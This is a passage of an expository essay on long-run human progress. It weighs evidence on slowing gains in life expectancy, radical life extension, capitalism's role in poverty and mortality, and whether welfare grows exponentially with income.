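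Forecasts of this kind have often been too gloomy, so the researchers tested five of the methods on people born between 1919 and 1938, whose lifespans they already knew. Some methods underestimated those lifespans, but the errors were smaller than the slowdown in the new forecasts. Deaths already on record for everyone in the study are more persuasive evidence. In Switzerland, deaths before age five account for over half of the slowdown, and deaths before age 20 account for 70%. Even if death rates fell twice as fast as forecast, the Swiss gain would be 0.32 years per birth year, compared with 0.52 for the earlier cohorts.

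The forecast slowdown looks sharper than it is because the baseline is the early twentieth century, when child deaths were falling fast and cohort life expectancy rose by 0.46 years per year of birth. By Missov and Lenart's formula, if period life expectancy keeps rising by 0.25 years a year, cohort life expectancy rises by 0.33. Measured against 0.33, the forecast slowdown is 13% to 34%. This comparison is rough because the formula assumes equal progress at all ages.

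*Potential and challenges for sustainable progress in human longevity* (Bonnet, Alliger and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on the other side. It covers 450 regions of Western Europe from 1992 to 2019. In the lowest-ranked tenth of regions, men's yearly gain in life expectancy fell from 129 days in the 1990s to 59 in the 2010s. In the top tenth, it fell only from 90 to 77. The general slowdown coincided with worse death rates at ages 55 to 74, particularly in Germany and France. People in the leading regions avoided it, so biology alone cannot explain it. But women in the leading regions gained only 44 days a year in the 2010s, or 1.2 years a decade, half the pace of Oeppen and Vaupel's line.

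Whether the gain is slowing is a separate question from whether there is a maximum age. Some researchers find that the yearly risk of death stops rising after about 105 and stays near 50%, which would mean there is no fixed limit. Gavrilov and Gavrilova suspect that this plateau comes from bad records. Among Americans born in 1900 and listed as reaching 109 or more, they could not confirm the age in 35% of cases, and when they removed the doubtful cases, the risk kept rising. Even if the plateau is real, it would make little practical difference, because at a 50% yearly risk only about one in 4,000 people aged 110 would reach 122, the age of the oldest person on record.

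### Healthy years and equal lifespans

Extra years of life add less to welfare if people spend them ill. The World Health Organization estimates that people born in 2023 could expect to live 73.3 years, 62.8 of them in good health, according to Global Issues' *Global life expectancy bounces back to near pre-pandemic levels, WHO says* (2026). Life expectancy had almost returned to its 2019 level by then, but healthy life expectancy was still 0.4 years short.

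Long-run trends in health depend on how researchers define it. Vaupel and colleagues report that people describe themselves as healthy for longer than they used to, and that dementia now begins later. But diagnoses of chronic disease have risen, partly because medicine keeps alive people who would once have died. Vaupel and colleagues think the balance between healthy and unhealthy years may have stayed about the same.

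Lifespans have become more equal much more steadily than incomes have. Preventing early deaths raises the average lifespan and narrows the spread. Postponing death by the same amount for all adults raises the average but hardly changes the spread, so the narrowing has slowed in countries where few people die young. *Estimating the burden of the COVID-19 pandemic on mortality* finds that women's life expectancy in England and Wales rose by 2.1 years between 2005 and 2019, while the standard deviation of their ages at death fell only from 13.8 to 13.5 years. In Denmark, life expectancy at 30 has risen in every income group, but *Variability Matters* reports that lifespans have become less equal among disadvantaged people.

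### Radical life extension

In 2001 Kurzweil predicted that within ten years medicine would be adding more than a year to life expectancy every year. Since 1995 world life expectancy has risen by about 0.3 years per year.

The gerontologist Aubrey de Grey made a similar case in *Escape Velocity* (2004). People reach "escape velocity" when treatments improve so quickly that their risk of dying stops rising with age. Under Gompertz's law, that requires death rates at each age to fall by about 8% a year, three times as fast as they fell in Japan between 1960 and 2008. A man of 60 whose risk of dying stayed at 0.95% a year could expect to live another 105 years.

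Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, argued in 2024 that AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten, and might double the human lifespan to about 150. He considered such a doubling in line with the past, because life expectancy nearly doubled during the twentieth century. But he acknowledged that much of that gain came from fewer children dying. At Oeppen and Vaupel's pace, a hundred years of progress would add 25 years to life expectancy, even if AI fit it into ten.

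For people to reach 150, medicine would probably have to slow ageing, which means lowering β instead of α. Halving β from birth would raise life expectancy in the American example from 79 to about 142. A man who began a treatment with this effect at 40 could expect to live to about 105 instead of 80.

Some evidence from animals supports optimism about extending life. Silencing a single gene can nearly double a worm's lifespan, and *Why We Can Thrive past Seventy‐Five* also points to work on clearing worn-out cells and resetting cells to a younger state. *Self‐Giving and Reflections on Life Extension* is sceptical that anyone could hold back ageing without serious side effects, because the body's systems are so interconnected. Christensen (2023), in *Biodemography of Aging, Celebrating James W. Vaupel, PhD*, describes comparisons between primate populations which suggest that life expectancy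 can keep rising but that the rate of ageing probably cannot be slowed.

AI might quickly find a treatment that slows ageing, but doctors would still need decades to learn whether people who took it at 50 were dying less often at 90. Past gains don't support a forecast of 150, but they can't rule one out either, because none of them clearly came from slowing ageing. In the simulations in *Drewnowski's index to measure lifespan variation* (2021), slower ageing spreads deaths over a wider range of ages, so a successful treatment would also bring back some of the inequality in lifespans that earlier progress removed.

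## How much of the improvement came from technology and capitalism?

Incomes and lifespans rose during the same two centuries in which machines and markets spread around the world. But schools, sewers, trade unions, elections and European empires spread too, so the timing alone can't show what caused the improvement. To credit capitalism, a historian has to estimate how people would have lived without it, usually by comparing countries that became capitalist with countries that did not, or one country before and after the change.

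Either comparison needs a start date for capitalism, which depends on how capitalism is defined. The sociologist Tibor Rutar (2024), in *Re-examining extreme poverty before and after the transition to capitalism, 1300s–1900s*, defines it as an economy in which producers have secure property, depend on markets for their living and have to compete. By this definition, only England, and possibly the Netherlands, was capitalist before 1800. Sullivan and Hickel (2023), in *Capitalism and extreme poverty*, follow the sociologist Immanuel Wallerstein in defining capitalism as a world system in which a rich "core" takes cheap labour and resources from a "periphery". That system began around 1500 and included forced labour in Spanish Mexico, which Rutar does not count as capitalist. Much early colonial violence therefore counts against capitalism only under Sullivan and Hickel's definition.

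### Where sustained growth began

One argument for crediting technology and capitalism is that sustained growth in income per person began in north-western Europe, which had large markets and many inventors. Rutar reproduces estimates in which output per worker in England pulls ahead of most of the continent after 1600. Historians who agree on this still disagree about which feature of the region mattered.

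The economic historian Joel Mokyr attributes the improvement mainly to knowledge. In *A Culture of Growth* (2016), he argues that between 1500 and 1700 European scholars came to believe that studying nature should improve ordinary life. They exchanged findings across borders, and a thinker whose ideas offended one ruler could move to another country. Craftsmen had long known that certain techniques worked. Once people also understood why, they could improve those techniques further, and invention no longer stalled.

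Deirdre McCloskey dislikes the word "capitalism" because people accumulated capital for thousands of years without becoming rich. In *Bourgeois Dignity* (2010) she attributes modern enrichment to a change in attitudes, first in Holland and then in Britain, that gave merchants and inventors more freedom and respect. J. Bradford DeLong places the turning point later, in about 1870. In *Slouching Towards Utopia* (2022) he argues that the industrial research laboratory, the large corporation and cheap global transport made invention routine. He estimates that useful technological knowledge grew by about 0.45% a year in the century before 1870 and about 2.1% a year afterwards.

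All these accounts fit the facts, because the first industrial revolution began in just one country, Britain. Britain also had cheap coal, a powerful navy and colonies, and a single case can't show which of its features were necessary.

The closest thing to an experiment came after 1945, when the victorious powers divided Korea and Germany. The halves of each country shared a language, a history and access to much the same scientific knowledge. The halves with market economies became far richer, and income per person in South Korea is now more than twenty times that in the North. This is strong evidence that markets do better than central planning, although North Korea's isolation and dictatorship must explain some of the gap. The case for leaving markets alone is weaker, because the South Korean government directed credit and industry for decades.

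### Who received the gains from innovation

If innovators kept most of the value they created, technology could have enriched a few people and left everyone else no better off. In *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004), Nordhaus tested whether innovators kept most of the value. The title refers to the economist Joseph Schumpeter, who argued that the hope of temporary extra profit drives innovation.

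In Nordhaus's model, an innovation lowers a firm's costs. If the firm cuts its price by less than its costs fell, it keeps the difference as profit above the ordinary return on its capital. Rivals copy the innovation and gradually force the price down, which passes the rest of the saving to buyers. Nordhaus compared productivity growth with prices and profits in American business outside farming from 1948 to 2001. He estimated that innovators at first kept about 7% of the gain, and judged that this share shrank by about 20% a year. An innovation that saved $100 a year permanently would earn the innovator $7 in the first year and less than $1 in the tenth. Over the life of their innovations, innovators captured about 2.2% of the total benefit.

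Nordhaus (2005), in *Schumpeterian Profits and the Alchemist Fallacy*, added estimates for major industries and again found that innovators keep only a minuscule fraction.

Nordhaus measured the benefits of innovation by productivity growth, some of which comes from research that governments and universities give away. Companies could therefore keep more than 2% of the gains from their own inventions. The estimate also doesn't show how the other 98% was divided. During Engels' pause, for example, weavers gained little from cheaper cloth because they needed cheaper bread.

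### Poverty after market reform

In the late 1970s, China began letting farming households sell their surplus crops, and it later opened up to private business and foreign trade. India removed many of its controls on industry and imports in 1991. Extreme poverty then fell greatly in both countries. In China, the share of people below the World Bank's old line of $1.90 a day fell from 66% in 1990 to 19% in 2005.

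Sullivan and Hickel reply that the line uses prices from the whole economy, while poor people mainly need food, fuel and shelter. They prefer a "basic needs" line, which is the lowest cost of a diet with 2,100 calories and 50 grams of protein a day, plus a few necessities such as clothing and fuel. Using that measure, the economic historian Michail Moatsos estimated that 0.2% of people in China were poor in 1990, 68% in 1995 and 24% in 2005. Sullivan and Hickel attribute the rise to the end of cheap state-supplied food.

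Moatsos himself doubted the result, because shops in 1990 may not have had goods to sell at the official prices. Sullivan and Hickel answer that other research shows China's state system generally delivered the essentials. The figures are still hard to believe. If two-thirds of Chinese people had become unable to afford basic food within five years, deaths should have soared, but there is no record that they did.

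A more serious problem is that reform came alongside other policies. China raised the prices it paid farmers, and its reforms followed three decades of investment in schools and basic health care. Its government kept control of the banks and much of heavy industry. In India, growth picked up around 1980, a decade before the main reforms.

Other countries also freed their markets, with much worse results. Sullivan and Hickel point to the programmes that the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund imposed on Latin America and Africa in the 1980s and 1990s, during which wages often stagnated or fell. Those countries were already in debt crises, so their results don't isolate the effect of freeing markets either. The evidence from China shows that replacing collective farms and central planning with markets can reduce poverty very quickly, but it can't show how much further a government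 should go in freeing markets.

### Did early capitalism make people poorer?

Many popular writers say that nearly everyone lived in extreme poverty until about 1820. Sullivan and Hickel object that this view rests on GDP estimates, which largely leave out what people grew, gathered or grazed on common land. If a landowner fences off a forest and sells the timber, GDP rises even though the villagers have lost their fuel.

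They look instead at wages, heights and deaths. For wages they use the "welfare ratio", which economic historians calculate from old account books:

welfare ratio = (daily wage × 250 working days) / yearly cost of subsistence for a family of four

A ratio of 1 means an unskilled city labourer earned just enough to keep a family of four out of extreme poverty. The table gives their account of what happened as each region joined the capitalist world system.

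| Region | What happened to wages | When they recovered |
|---|---|---|
| North-western Europe | Fell in the 1500s from their 15th-century level | 1880s |
| Mexico | Fell about 70% from the mid-1700s to 1810 | Mid-20th century, then fell again |
| Ghana | Fell 81% from the 1720s to the 1860s | 1950s |
| India | Often below subsistence in the 1700s and 1800s | Still below their early peak in the 2000s |
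| China | Fell from 50% above subsistence to below it | After 1949 |

Sullivan and Hickel also count years of famine in Western Europe, which rose from 16 in the 15th century to 61 in the 17th. They conclude that capitalism caused a long decline in welfare, and that progress came later from labour movements, public services and the end of colonial rule.

Rutar accepts part of this. He agrees it is unlikely that 90% of the world lived in extreme poverty before 1800, though he thinks the data are too thin for even a rough global figure and that the share may have been fairly high in some regions. He also agrees that Indian labourers were better off before colonial rule. Allen's estimates are consistent with this, putting extreme poverty in England at 20–30% in 1290 and 5–10% by 1688. For India, he estimates 23% in 1810, based on a survey of one region, and more than 50% in the 1980s.

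But Rutar disputes that capitalism caused the decline in Europe. Wages in the 15th century were unusually high because the Black Death had killed so many people that employers had to compete for workers. As the population recovered, wages fell across most of the continent. They held up best in London, Antwerp and Amsterdam, the cities where Rutar thinks capitalism was emerging. Sullivan and Hickel credit the high wages to peasant and worker revolts, but wages rose after the plague even where rulers crushed the revolts.

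The choice of baseline also explains why they date progress in Europe from the 1880s, when wages in the core passed their post-plague peak. British real wages had already been rising since about 1840.

Rutar's other evidence comes from places that Sullivan and Hickel leave out. Japan was almost closed to Western trade until 1853, yet its unskilled labourers were below subsistence throughout the records, which begin in 1741. Their living standards rose after the country opened and industrialised. In the Aztec Empire just before the Spanish conquest, about 51% of people were well below subsistence and another 43% were at it. The Aztec figures were not yet available to Sullivan and Hickel, but the Japanese ones were in a dataset they used. In China, most of the eighteenth-century fall in wages came between 1730 and 1750, before Sullivan and Hickel say European pressure arrived.

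Rutar's own method is flawed because he identifies capitalism partly by its result, a sustained rise in GDP per person. A country that adopted markets and private property but stayed poor would look pre-capitalist on that test, which tilts the comparison in capitalism's favour. He accepts that Sullivan and Hickel's conclusions hold under their own definition of capitalism.

Both sides rely on fragile data. The wage records come mostly from large institutions in cities, while most people lived on farms. Sullivan and Hickel acknowledge that the figure of 250 working days a year is arbitrary. If a labourer with a ratio of 1.5 found work on only 150 days, his true ratio was 0.9, below subsistence. They reply that common land and the earnings of women and children would raise incomes, and that height data support the wage trend. But only Germany and Poland have height data from the 16th century,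 and another series that Rutar cites shows average European height staying between 169 and 171 cm from the 12th century to the 18th.

Sullivan and Hickel respond to explanations based on population growth by arguing that how many people the land can feed depends on politics. Mexican wages fell to subsistence around 1800, when the country had 5 million people, although it may have had as many as 18 million before the conquest. They blame the low wages on a colonial economy that used the land to enrich an elite. The Aztec figures weaken this argument because they suggest that most of the larger pre-conquest population was also very poor.

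### Colonies and the environment

The harm that colonial rule did is easier to establish than its contribution to European wealth. In India, life expectancy fell from 26.7 years in the 1880s to 21.9 in the 1910s. Sullivan and Hickel estimate 50 million excess deaths between 1891 and 1920 compared with the death rate of the 1880s, or 165 million between 1880 and 1920 compared with that of England in the 16th and 17th centuries. The second estimate assumes that India would otherwise have been as healthy as early modern England, and nobody knows whether it would have been. Both estimates include deaths from the 1918 influenza pandemic, which killed at least 12 million people in India, although poverty and poor health care probably made it deadlier.

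Britain gained from its empire. It exported perhaps 30–40% of the extra industrial goods it made between 1660 and 1815, mostly to the Americas, Asia and Africa. Rutar cites an estimate that losing all foreign trade would have reduced British welfare by only 4% in the 1760s, but by 25–30% in the 1850s. This estimate covers trade of every kind, so it doesn't measure how much of the gain came from force. Spain and Portugal took huge quantities of precious metal from their colonies but grew slowly, so plunder alone was not enough to start modern growth.

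Some estimates of what Britain took from India are very large because they add compound interest. At 5% a year, £1 taken becomes about £17,000 after 200 years. These estimates are relevant to what Britain might owe, but are little help in working out how much of its industrial growth the money paid for.

Environmental damage should also be counted. The coal, oil and gas that powered industry are now warming the climate, and much of the harm will fall on people who gained little from the growth. Hickel calculated in 2020 that richer countries were responsible for 92% of the carbon dioxide emitted beyond a safe level. But the Soviet Union also polluted heavily, so the damage has more to do with industrial technology than with who owned the factories.

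### When technology raises wages

The economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson think technology can make workers better off but often does not. In *Power and Progress* (2023) they criticise the idea of a "productivity bandwagon", in which higher productivity automatically raises wages.

Their argument depends on the difference between average and marginal productivity. Average productivity is output per worker, while marginal productivity is the output one more worker would add. Suppose ten weavers make 100 rolls of cloth a week, and the owner buys machines that let two people make 150. Output per worker rises from 10 rolls to 75. But if an extra worker would add almost nothing, the owner has no reason to hire one or to pay more to keep anyone. Technology raises the demand for labour when it creates new work, as railways did for drivers, clerks, engineers and station staff.

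Even then, workers may gain nothing if they have no bargaining power. The cotton gin made cotton much quicker to clean and American plantations far more profitable, and plantation owners responded by forcing more enslaved people to grow cotton, often after selling them away from their families. Acemoglu and Johnson argue that ordinary Britons shared in industrial growth only when technology created new tasks and when unions, wider voting rights and factory laws gave workers more power. They think this combination returned in rich countries after the Second World War and has weakened since about 1980, especially in the United States.

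The cotton gin example is convincing, but the British one is less so. British wages began to catch up with output in the 1840s, while most working men could not vote until 1867 or later and unions lacked full legal protection until 1871. This timing fits an explanation based on new kinds of work better than one based on political power. It also fits Allen's explanation that wages could not catch up until enough capital had built up. Political reform may have mattered more for shorter hours, safer factories and public health.

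### Why fewer people died

Mortality is a good test of these arguments because researchers can compare specific causes. Higher incomes let people buy better food and housing, public health gives them clean water and sewers, and medicine prevents or cures disease. Knowledge of germs also leads people to wash their hands or boil milk at home.

Medicine's early contribution was much smaller than many people assume. Tuberculosis killed 194 of every 100,000 Americans in 1900 and 71 in 1930, according to NBER's *Public Health Efforts and the US Mortality Transition*, but the first effective drug did not arrive until the 1940s. The physician Thomas McKeown used similar evidence from England to argue that the main cause of the fall in deaths was better nutrition, made possible by higher incomes.

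In 1975 the demographer Samuel Preston showed that income could not fully explain the rise in life expectancy. He plotted life expectancy against income per person for many countries. At any given date, people lived longer in richer countries, but the whole curve moved upwards over time, so a country in the 1960s had a higher life expectancy than one with the same real income in the 1930s. He attributed only 10–25% of the worldwide gain between those decades to rising incomes and the rest to whatever had moved the curve, which would include vaccines, insecticides, antibiotics and better public health.

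Clean water seemed to explain much of the fall in mortality in American cities. In *The Role of Public Health Improvements in Health Advances* (2005), David Cutler and Grant Miller studied 13 cities that began to filter and chlorinate their water in different years. If clean water saves lives, deaths should fall in each city soon after treatment starts, compared with cities that have not yet changed. Using data from 1900 to 1936, Cutler and Miller concluded that clean water explained nearly half of the fall in total mortality and about three-quarters of the fall in infant mortality.

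Anderson, Charles and Rees (2022), in *Reexamining the Contribution of Public Health Efforts*, studied 25 cities up to 1940 and found much smaller effects. Filtering water lowered infant mortality by 11–12%, but they found no contribution from chlorination, sewage treatment or cleaner milk.

Anderson and colleagues also rechecked the original data and found that 79 of the 410 infant death counts were wrong. When they corrected the counts, the estimated reduction in infant mortality due to filtration fell from 35% to 12%.

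Cutler and Miller (2022) accepted the corrections and agreed that the effect on infants was smaller, but they still attribute 38% of the fall in total mortality to filtration, down from 43% in their original estimate. The remaining disagreement is partly about how to treat years in which a city filtered its water for only some months, and partly about how to estimate a city's population, and therefore its death rate, between the censuses taken every ten years. According to NBER, the effect on total mortality is half as large as in the original study when one consistent set of census estimates is used, which would reduce filtration's share to roughly a fifth.

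Average effects can also hide who benefited. In a related study of 1906 to 1938, chlorination had no visible effect on deaths among White infants but lowered deaths among Black infants by 9%, possibly because Black families were less able to boil or disinfect their own water. Another study found that filtration reduced deaths from diarrhoea among young children in the cooler months but not in summer, when such deaths were most common. This suggests that spoiled food or contact between people caused the summer deaths, and that refrigeration might have helped.

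The early campaign against tuberculosis also achieved little. Opening a state sanatorium, where patients lived apart from other people, reduced deaths from the disease by almost 4%. Requiring cases to be reported to health officials reduced deaths modestly, but the other measures, such as bans on spitting, had no clear effect. Anderson and colleagues suggest that better food and living conditions caused most of the decline in deaths, but call this "an educated guess". None of these studies tested that explanation directly, and their data start in 1900, when urban death rates had been falling for decades and many cities had already built sewers.

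Even with perfect data, we could not say what percentage of the improvement came from technology or from capitalism. A city that filtered its water, for example, needed scientific knowledge, engineers, and enough wealth to tax or borrow against. If a filter saves 100 lives and the city could not have built it without both the knowledge and the money, then removing either one would lose all 100 lives, so each is responsible for the whole gain.

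China had no capitalist economy under Mao Zedong, but it expanded basic health care and education. According to research that Sullivan and Hickel cite, its rise in life expectancy between 1950 and 1980 was the fastest sustained increase on record for any population, despite a famine from 1958 to 1961 that killed tens of millions. A poor country could therefore use modern medical knowledge to save lives without markets, though some of that knowledge came from capitalist countries.

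After 1978 China's farm incomes rose quickly, but the rural health system lost much of its funding. Between 1978 and 1984 infant mortality rose from 37 to 50 per 1,000 births, and life expectancy fell by about six months. The one-child policy, introduced in the same period, may also have contributed to the rise in infant deaths.

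## Does exponential growth in income mean exponential growth in welfare?

Exponential growth in income leads to exponential growth in welfare only if extra income keeps enough of its value as people get richer. Economists describe this with a utility function, a formula that gives the utility of a year from a person's consumption in that year, c. They often use the natural logarithm:

u = ln(c)

If welfare is measured as the natural logarithm of consumption, it rises by 0.69 every time consumption doubles, whether from $1,000 to $2,000 or from $50,000 to $100,000. When consumption grows 2% a year, it doubles about every 35 years, so welfare rises linearly while consumption grows exponentially.

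Extra income may lose its value faster than that. Suppose that

u = ū − 1/c

where ū is a constant and consumption starts at 1. The first doubling adds 0.5 to utility, the second 0.25 and the third 0.125. Utility gets closer and closer to ū but never reaches it, however rich people become.

Both formulas belong to one family:

u = ū + (c^(1−γ) − 1) / (1 − γ)

The number γ measures curvature, or how quickly extra consumption loses its value. As γ approaches 1, the formula becomes the logarithm plus a constant, and γ = 2 gives the version with a ceiling. The table shows how much utility each doubling adds.

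| Consumption rises from | γ = 0.5 | γ = 1 | γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | 0.83 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 2 to 4 | 1.17 | 0.69 | 0.25 |
| 4 to 8 | 1.66 | 0.69 | 0.13 |
| 8 to 16 | 2.34 | 0.69 | 0.06 |

Average world income has risen about sixteenfold since 1800, which is four doublings. If γ is 2, they have already delivered 94% of the welfare that rising consumption could ever add to the 1800 level. If γ is 1, the next doubling will add as much welfare as any earlier one. Utility itself can grow exponentially only if γ is below 1, and even then it grows more slowly than consumption.

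### How economists estimate the curvature

One way to estimate γ is to look at how people treat risk. Suppose a coin toss will decide whether someone lives on $50,000 or $100,000 a year. Someone who valued every dollar equally would want a guaranteed $75,000 a year to give up the gamble. Someone with γ = 1 would accept about $70,700, and someone with γ = 2 would accept about $66,700. Economists look for the value of γ that best fits the insurance people buy and the investments they choose. But people may also dislike uncertainty for its own sake, in which case this method overestimates how quickly extra money becomes less valuable as income rises.

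Economists also look at what people will pay for safety. If extra money matters much less to people as they get richer, rich people should give up far more of it than poor people to avoid the same small risk of death. *Population and Welfare* (Adhami, Bils and colleagues, 2025) fits the formula to the value Americans place on their lives. In its version, the value of a year of life rises in proportion to consumption if γ is about 0.8, and faster if γ is higher. The paper cites mixed evidence. In a review of more than 40 studies, the value of life usually rises less than proportionally with income, but in two studies of changes within countries, it rises more than proportionally.

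If γ is 0.8, welfare grows exponentially, but much more slowly than consumption. Consumption growth of 2% a year would raise utility by about 0.4% a year, so utility would double about every 170 years, while consumption would double every 35.

A γ of 2 for everyone is hard to believe. When Adhami and colleagues tried it, the formula implied that in 1960 the average life in 84 of 101 countries was worse than no life, which doesn't fit the evidence that people in poor countries value their lives. Curvature might still increase as people get richer, so this result doesn't rule out a ceiling.

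### Do people say they are happier when they are richer?

Researchers can also ask people how their lives are going. In 1974 the economist Richard Easterlin noticed what is now called the "Easterlin paradox": richer people in a country reported being happier than poorer people, but countries did not seem to get happier as they grew. The usual explanation is that people judge their lives by comparison with others, so a pay rise makes someone happier if their neighbours' pay stays the same, but not if everyone gets one.

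Stevenson and Wolfers (2008), in *Economic Growth and Subjective Well-Being*, replied that growth does raise happiness, and that comparisons with other people matter less than Easterlin thought. Sacks, Stevenson and Wolfers (2010), in *Subjective Well-Being, Income, Economic Development and Growth*, simplified and updated that work, using surveys that together cover 140 countries. The largest, the Gallup World Poll, asks people to place their lives on a ladder from 0, the worst possible life for them, to 10, the best.

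In nearly every comparison, satisfaction rose in a straight line with the logarithm of income, and the line did not flatten in rich countries. The table uses the estimates to show the effect of doubling income, in standard deviations of people's answers.

| Comparison | Gain in life satisfaction per doubling |
|---|---|
| Richer and poorer people in the same country | 0.21 to 0.35 |
| Richer and poorer countries | 0.21 to 0.28 |
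| The same countries over time, World Values Survey | 0.35 |
| The same countries over time, Eurobarometer | 0.12 |

The similarity of the first two rows is the main evidence against Easterlin's explanation. If only relative income mattered, richer people would be more satisfied than their poorer neighbours, but rich countries would be no more satisfied than poor ones. Sacks and colleagues conclude that a person's absolute income matters much more than their rank. They acknowledge that their correlations do not establish that income causes satisfaction.

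The estimates over time are the weakest. When Sacks and colleagues compared each country's first and last appearance in the World Values Survey, on average 11 years apart, satisfaction had risen more in countries that grew faster. But when they left out Russia, Hungary, Slovenia and South Korea, the estimated effect fell by almost half and was no longer clearly different from zero. Sacks and colleagues also accept that Americans had become no happier over 35 years of growth.

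*The Easterlin Paradox* (O'Connor, 2026) defends Easterlin by separating long-run trends from the business cycle. People become less happy in recessions and recover afterwards, so income and happiness move together over a few years even if they do not over several decades. O'Connor and Easterlin compared long-run trends in income and happiness in up to 123 countries and found no meaningful relationship, even among 71 less developed countries, where a logarithmic relationship would predict the largest gains in happiness per dollar. Nigeria's GDP per person more than quintupled between 1990 and 2012, yet life satisfaction fell.

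O'Connor also offers an explanation for the differences in satisfaction between countries. The countries that industrialised first were also the first to provide job protection and social insurance, and these policies, rather than income, might make their people more satisfied.

The two sides' estimates differ less than their conclusions do. The largest effect in O'Connor and Easterlin's work implies that raising growth by one percentage point would take about 100 years to raise happiness by one point, which O'Connor considers too small to matter. By then, income would be about 2.7 times what it would otherwise have been. The estimates that Sacks and colleagues favour imply that the same rise in income would raise happiness by 0.6 to 0.9 points, given that answers on a ten-point scale typically have a standard deviation of a little over two points. The two sides mainly disagree about whether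 long-run data show any effect of this size, since O'Connor and Easterlin's other estimates are smaller.

### Money and mood

Life satisfaction is a person's judgement of their life as a whole, which may differ from how they feel day to day. In 2010 Daniel Kahneman and Angus Deaton analysed more than 450,000 responses from Americans to yes-or-no questions about the previous day, such as whether they had smiled a lot. Happiness rose with income up to about $75,000 a year and then stopped rising. In 2021 Matthew Killingsworth found no such limit among 33,391 employed American adults, whose phones prompted them several times a day to rate how they felt on a continuous scale from "very bad" to "very good".

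Kahneman and Killingsworth then worked together to find out why they disagreed. With Mellers, they concluded in *Income and emotional well-being* (2023) that the older questions could not distinguish happy people from very happy ones. Respondents with high incomes scored 89% of the maximum on the positive questions, so their scores had little room to rise. In Killingsworth's data, average happiness kept rising with the logarithm of income. Among the least happy 15–20%, happiness levelled off at about $100,000, perhaps because money does little for grief or clinical depression. Among the happiest 30%, it seemed to rise faster above that income.

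The levelling off is less certain than the overall trend. Arslan (2024), in *The miseries that remain may yet be alleviated*, points out that the three researchers took the $100,000 threshold from the earlier study instead of estimating it. When Arslan reanalysed the data without assuming a threshold, a straight line fitted the unhappy group about as well as a curve did, at least up to $200,000.

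The effect of income on mood is small. People with household incomes of $250,000 rated their feelings about five points higher on a 100-point scale than people with $15,000, and the correlation between happiness and the logarithm of income was 0.09. Kahneman and Deaton had found that a fourfold difference in income affected mood about as much as whether it was the weekend, and less than a third as much as having a headache.

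The gap between $15,000 and $250,000 is proportionally about as large as the rise in average world income since 1800. But comparing poor and rich Americans today leaves out much of what that growth provided, because even poor Americans have clean water and vaccines, and most of their children survive. The five-point difference in mood between the two groups may therefore understate how much two centuries of growth improved people's mood.

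### What a ten-point scale can show

A survey with a fixed top score can't record exponential growth for long. If average satisfaction started at 5 out of 10 and grew by 2% a year, it would reach 10 after 35 years, when everyone in the country would have to rate their life as the best possible. Even the logarithmic pattern can't continue forever. At half a point per doubling of income, the average would go from 5 to 10 in ten doublings, or 350 years of 2% income growth.

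People may also change what they mean by each number. The ladder question asks about the best possible life "for you", and people's ideas of what is possible change as the world gets richer. A farmer in 1800 and an office worker today could both answer 6 even if the office worker's life is much better. Prati and Senik, in *Is it possible to raise national happiness?*, tried to correct for this with old American surveys that asked people to rate both their past and present lives. After the correction, Americans' well-being rose substantially from the 1950s to the early 2000s. The correction relies on people accurately remembering how good their lives were, so the result weakens the case for the paradox but doesn't settle the dispute.

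The surveys therefore give little support to the idea that welfare grows as fast as income. The more optimistic evidence fits linear growth in welfare, and the more pessimistic fits almost none.

### Turning a whole life into one number

Income is only one part of welfare. In *Beyond GDP?*, Jones and Klenow (2010) combine consumption, length of life, leisure and inequality in a measure of consumption-equivalent welfare. They imagine a person who will live as a randomly chosen member of some country, without knowing whether they will be rich or poor or how long they will live. France's welfare score, λ, is the factor by which this person's consumption in the United States would have to be multiplied to make life there exactly as good as life in France.

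In the simplest version of the calculation, the average utility of a year in country i is

uᵢ = ū + ln(cᵢ) + v(ℓᵢ) − σᵢ²/2

Here cᵢ is average consumption and v(ℓᵢ) is the value of leisure. The last term subtracts the cost of inequality, where σᵢ is the standard deviation of the logarithm of consumption. Inequality lowers average utility because of diminishing marginal utility. Multiplying uᵢ by life expectancy, eᵢ, gives the utility of a whole life. Setting this equal to the utility of an American life with consumption multiplied by λ gives

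ln(λ) = uᵢ × (eᵢ − e_US)/e_US + ln(cᵢ/c_US) + v(ℓᵢ) − v(ℓ_US) − (σᵢ² − σ_US²)/2

The first term is the value of the difference in life expectancy, and the others cover consumption, leisure and inequality. For their main results, Jones and Klenow use a more detailed version based on household surveys in 13 countries.

In 2005 French GDP per person was 67% of the American figure, and French consumption was 60%. But French people lived almost three years longer than Americans, worked 535 hours a year per person compared with 877, and had more equal incomes. When Jones and Klenow count all of this, they put French welfare at 92% of the American level. Most poor countries score lower on welfare than on income because their people die younger, and often because inequality is higher. Even so, the correlation between welfare and GDP per person across the 13 countries is 0.98, so GDP is a good guide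 to which countries are better off.

The same method can compare a country with its own past. In seven countries with suitable surveys, welfare grew by an average of 3.1% a year between the 1980s and the mid-2000s, while income grew by 2.1%. Over a century, these rates would multiply welfare about 21-fold and income about eightfold. Longer life accounts for the whole difference. In the United States, it added 0.9 percentage points to annual welfare growth, while longer working hours and rising inequality subtracted 0.4.

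Jones and Klenow's formula leaves out illness, crime, the natural environment and the possibility that people care about their neighbours' incomes. It also places very different values on lives in different countries. Their *Appendix for "Beyond GDP?"* (2016) reports that the formula values the remaining life of a 40-year-old at $5.9 million in the United States and about $10,000 in Malawi. With logarithmic utility, a year on very low consumption is worth little, so losing that year counts as a small loss. On this valuation, the average American is 106 times as well off as the average Malawian. If Jones and Klenow instead value the years Malawians lose to shorter life expectancy as Americans would, the ratio is 796.

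### The same history as a line and as an exponential

Consumption-equivalent welfare grows exponentially if it grows by 3.1% a year, but the formula behind it uses a logarithm, which turns exponential growth in consumption into a straight line. The table shows how both can be true in an imaginary country where a year of life starts with a utility of 4, consumption grows by 2% a year, and life expectancy rises by two years a decade.

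| | Year 0 | Year 50 | Year 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumption | 1 | 2.7 | 7.4 |
| Utility of one year | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Life expectancy | 60 | 70 | 80 |
| Utility of a whole life | 240 | 350 | 480 |
| Consumption-equivalent welfare | 1 | 5.4 | 31 |

Life expectancy and the utility of a year of life both rise linearly. Lifetime utility, the product of the two, doubles in a century, while consumption-equivalent welfare rises 31-fold.

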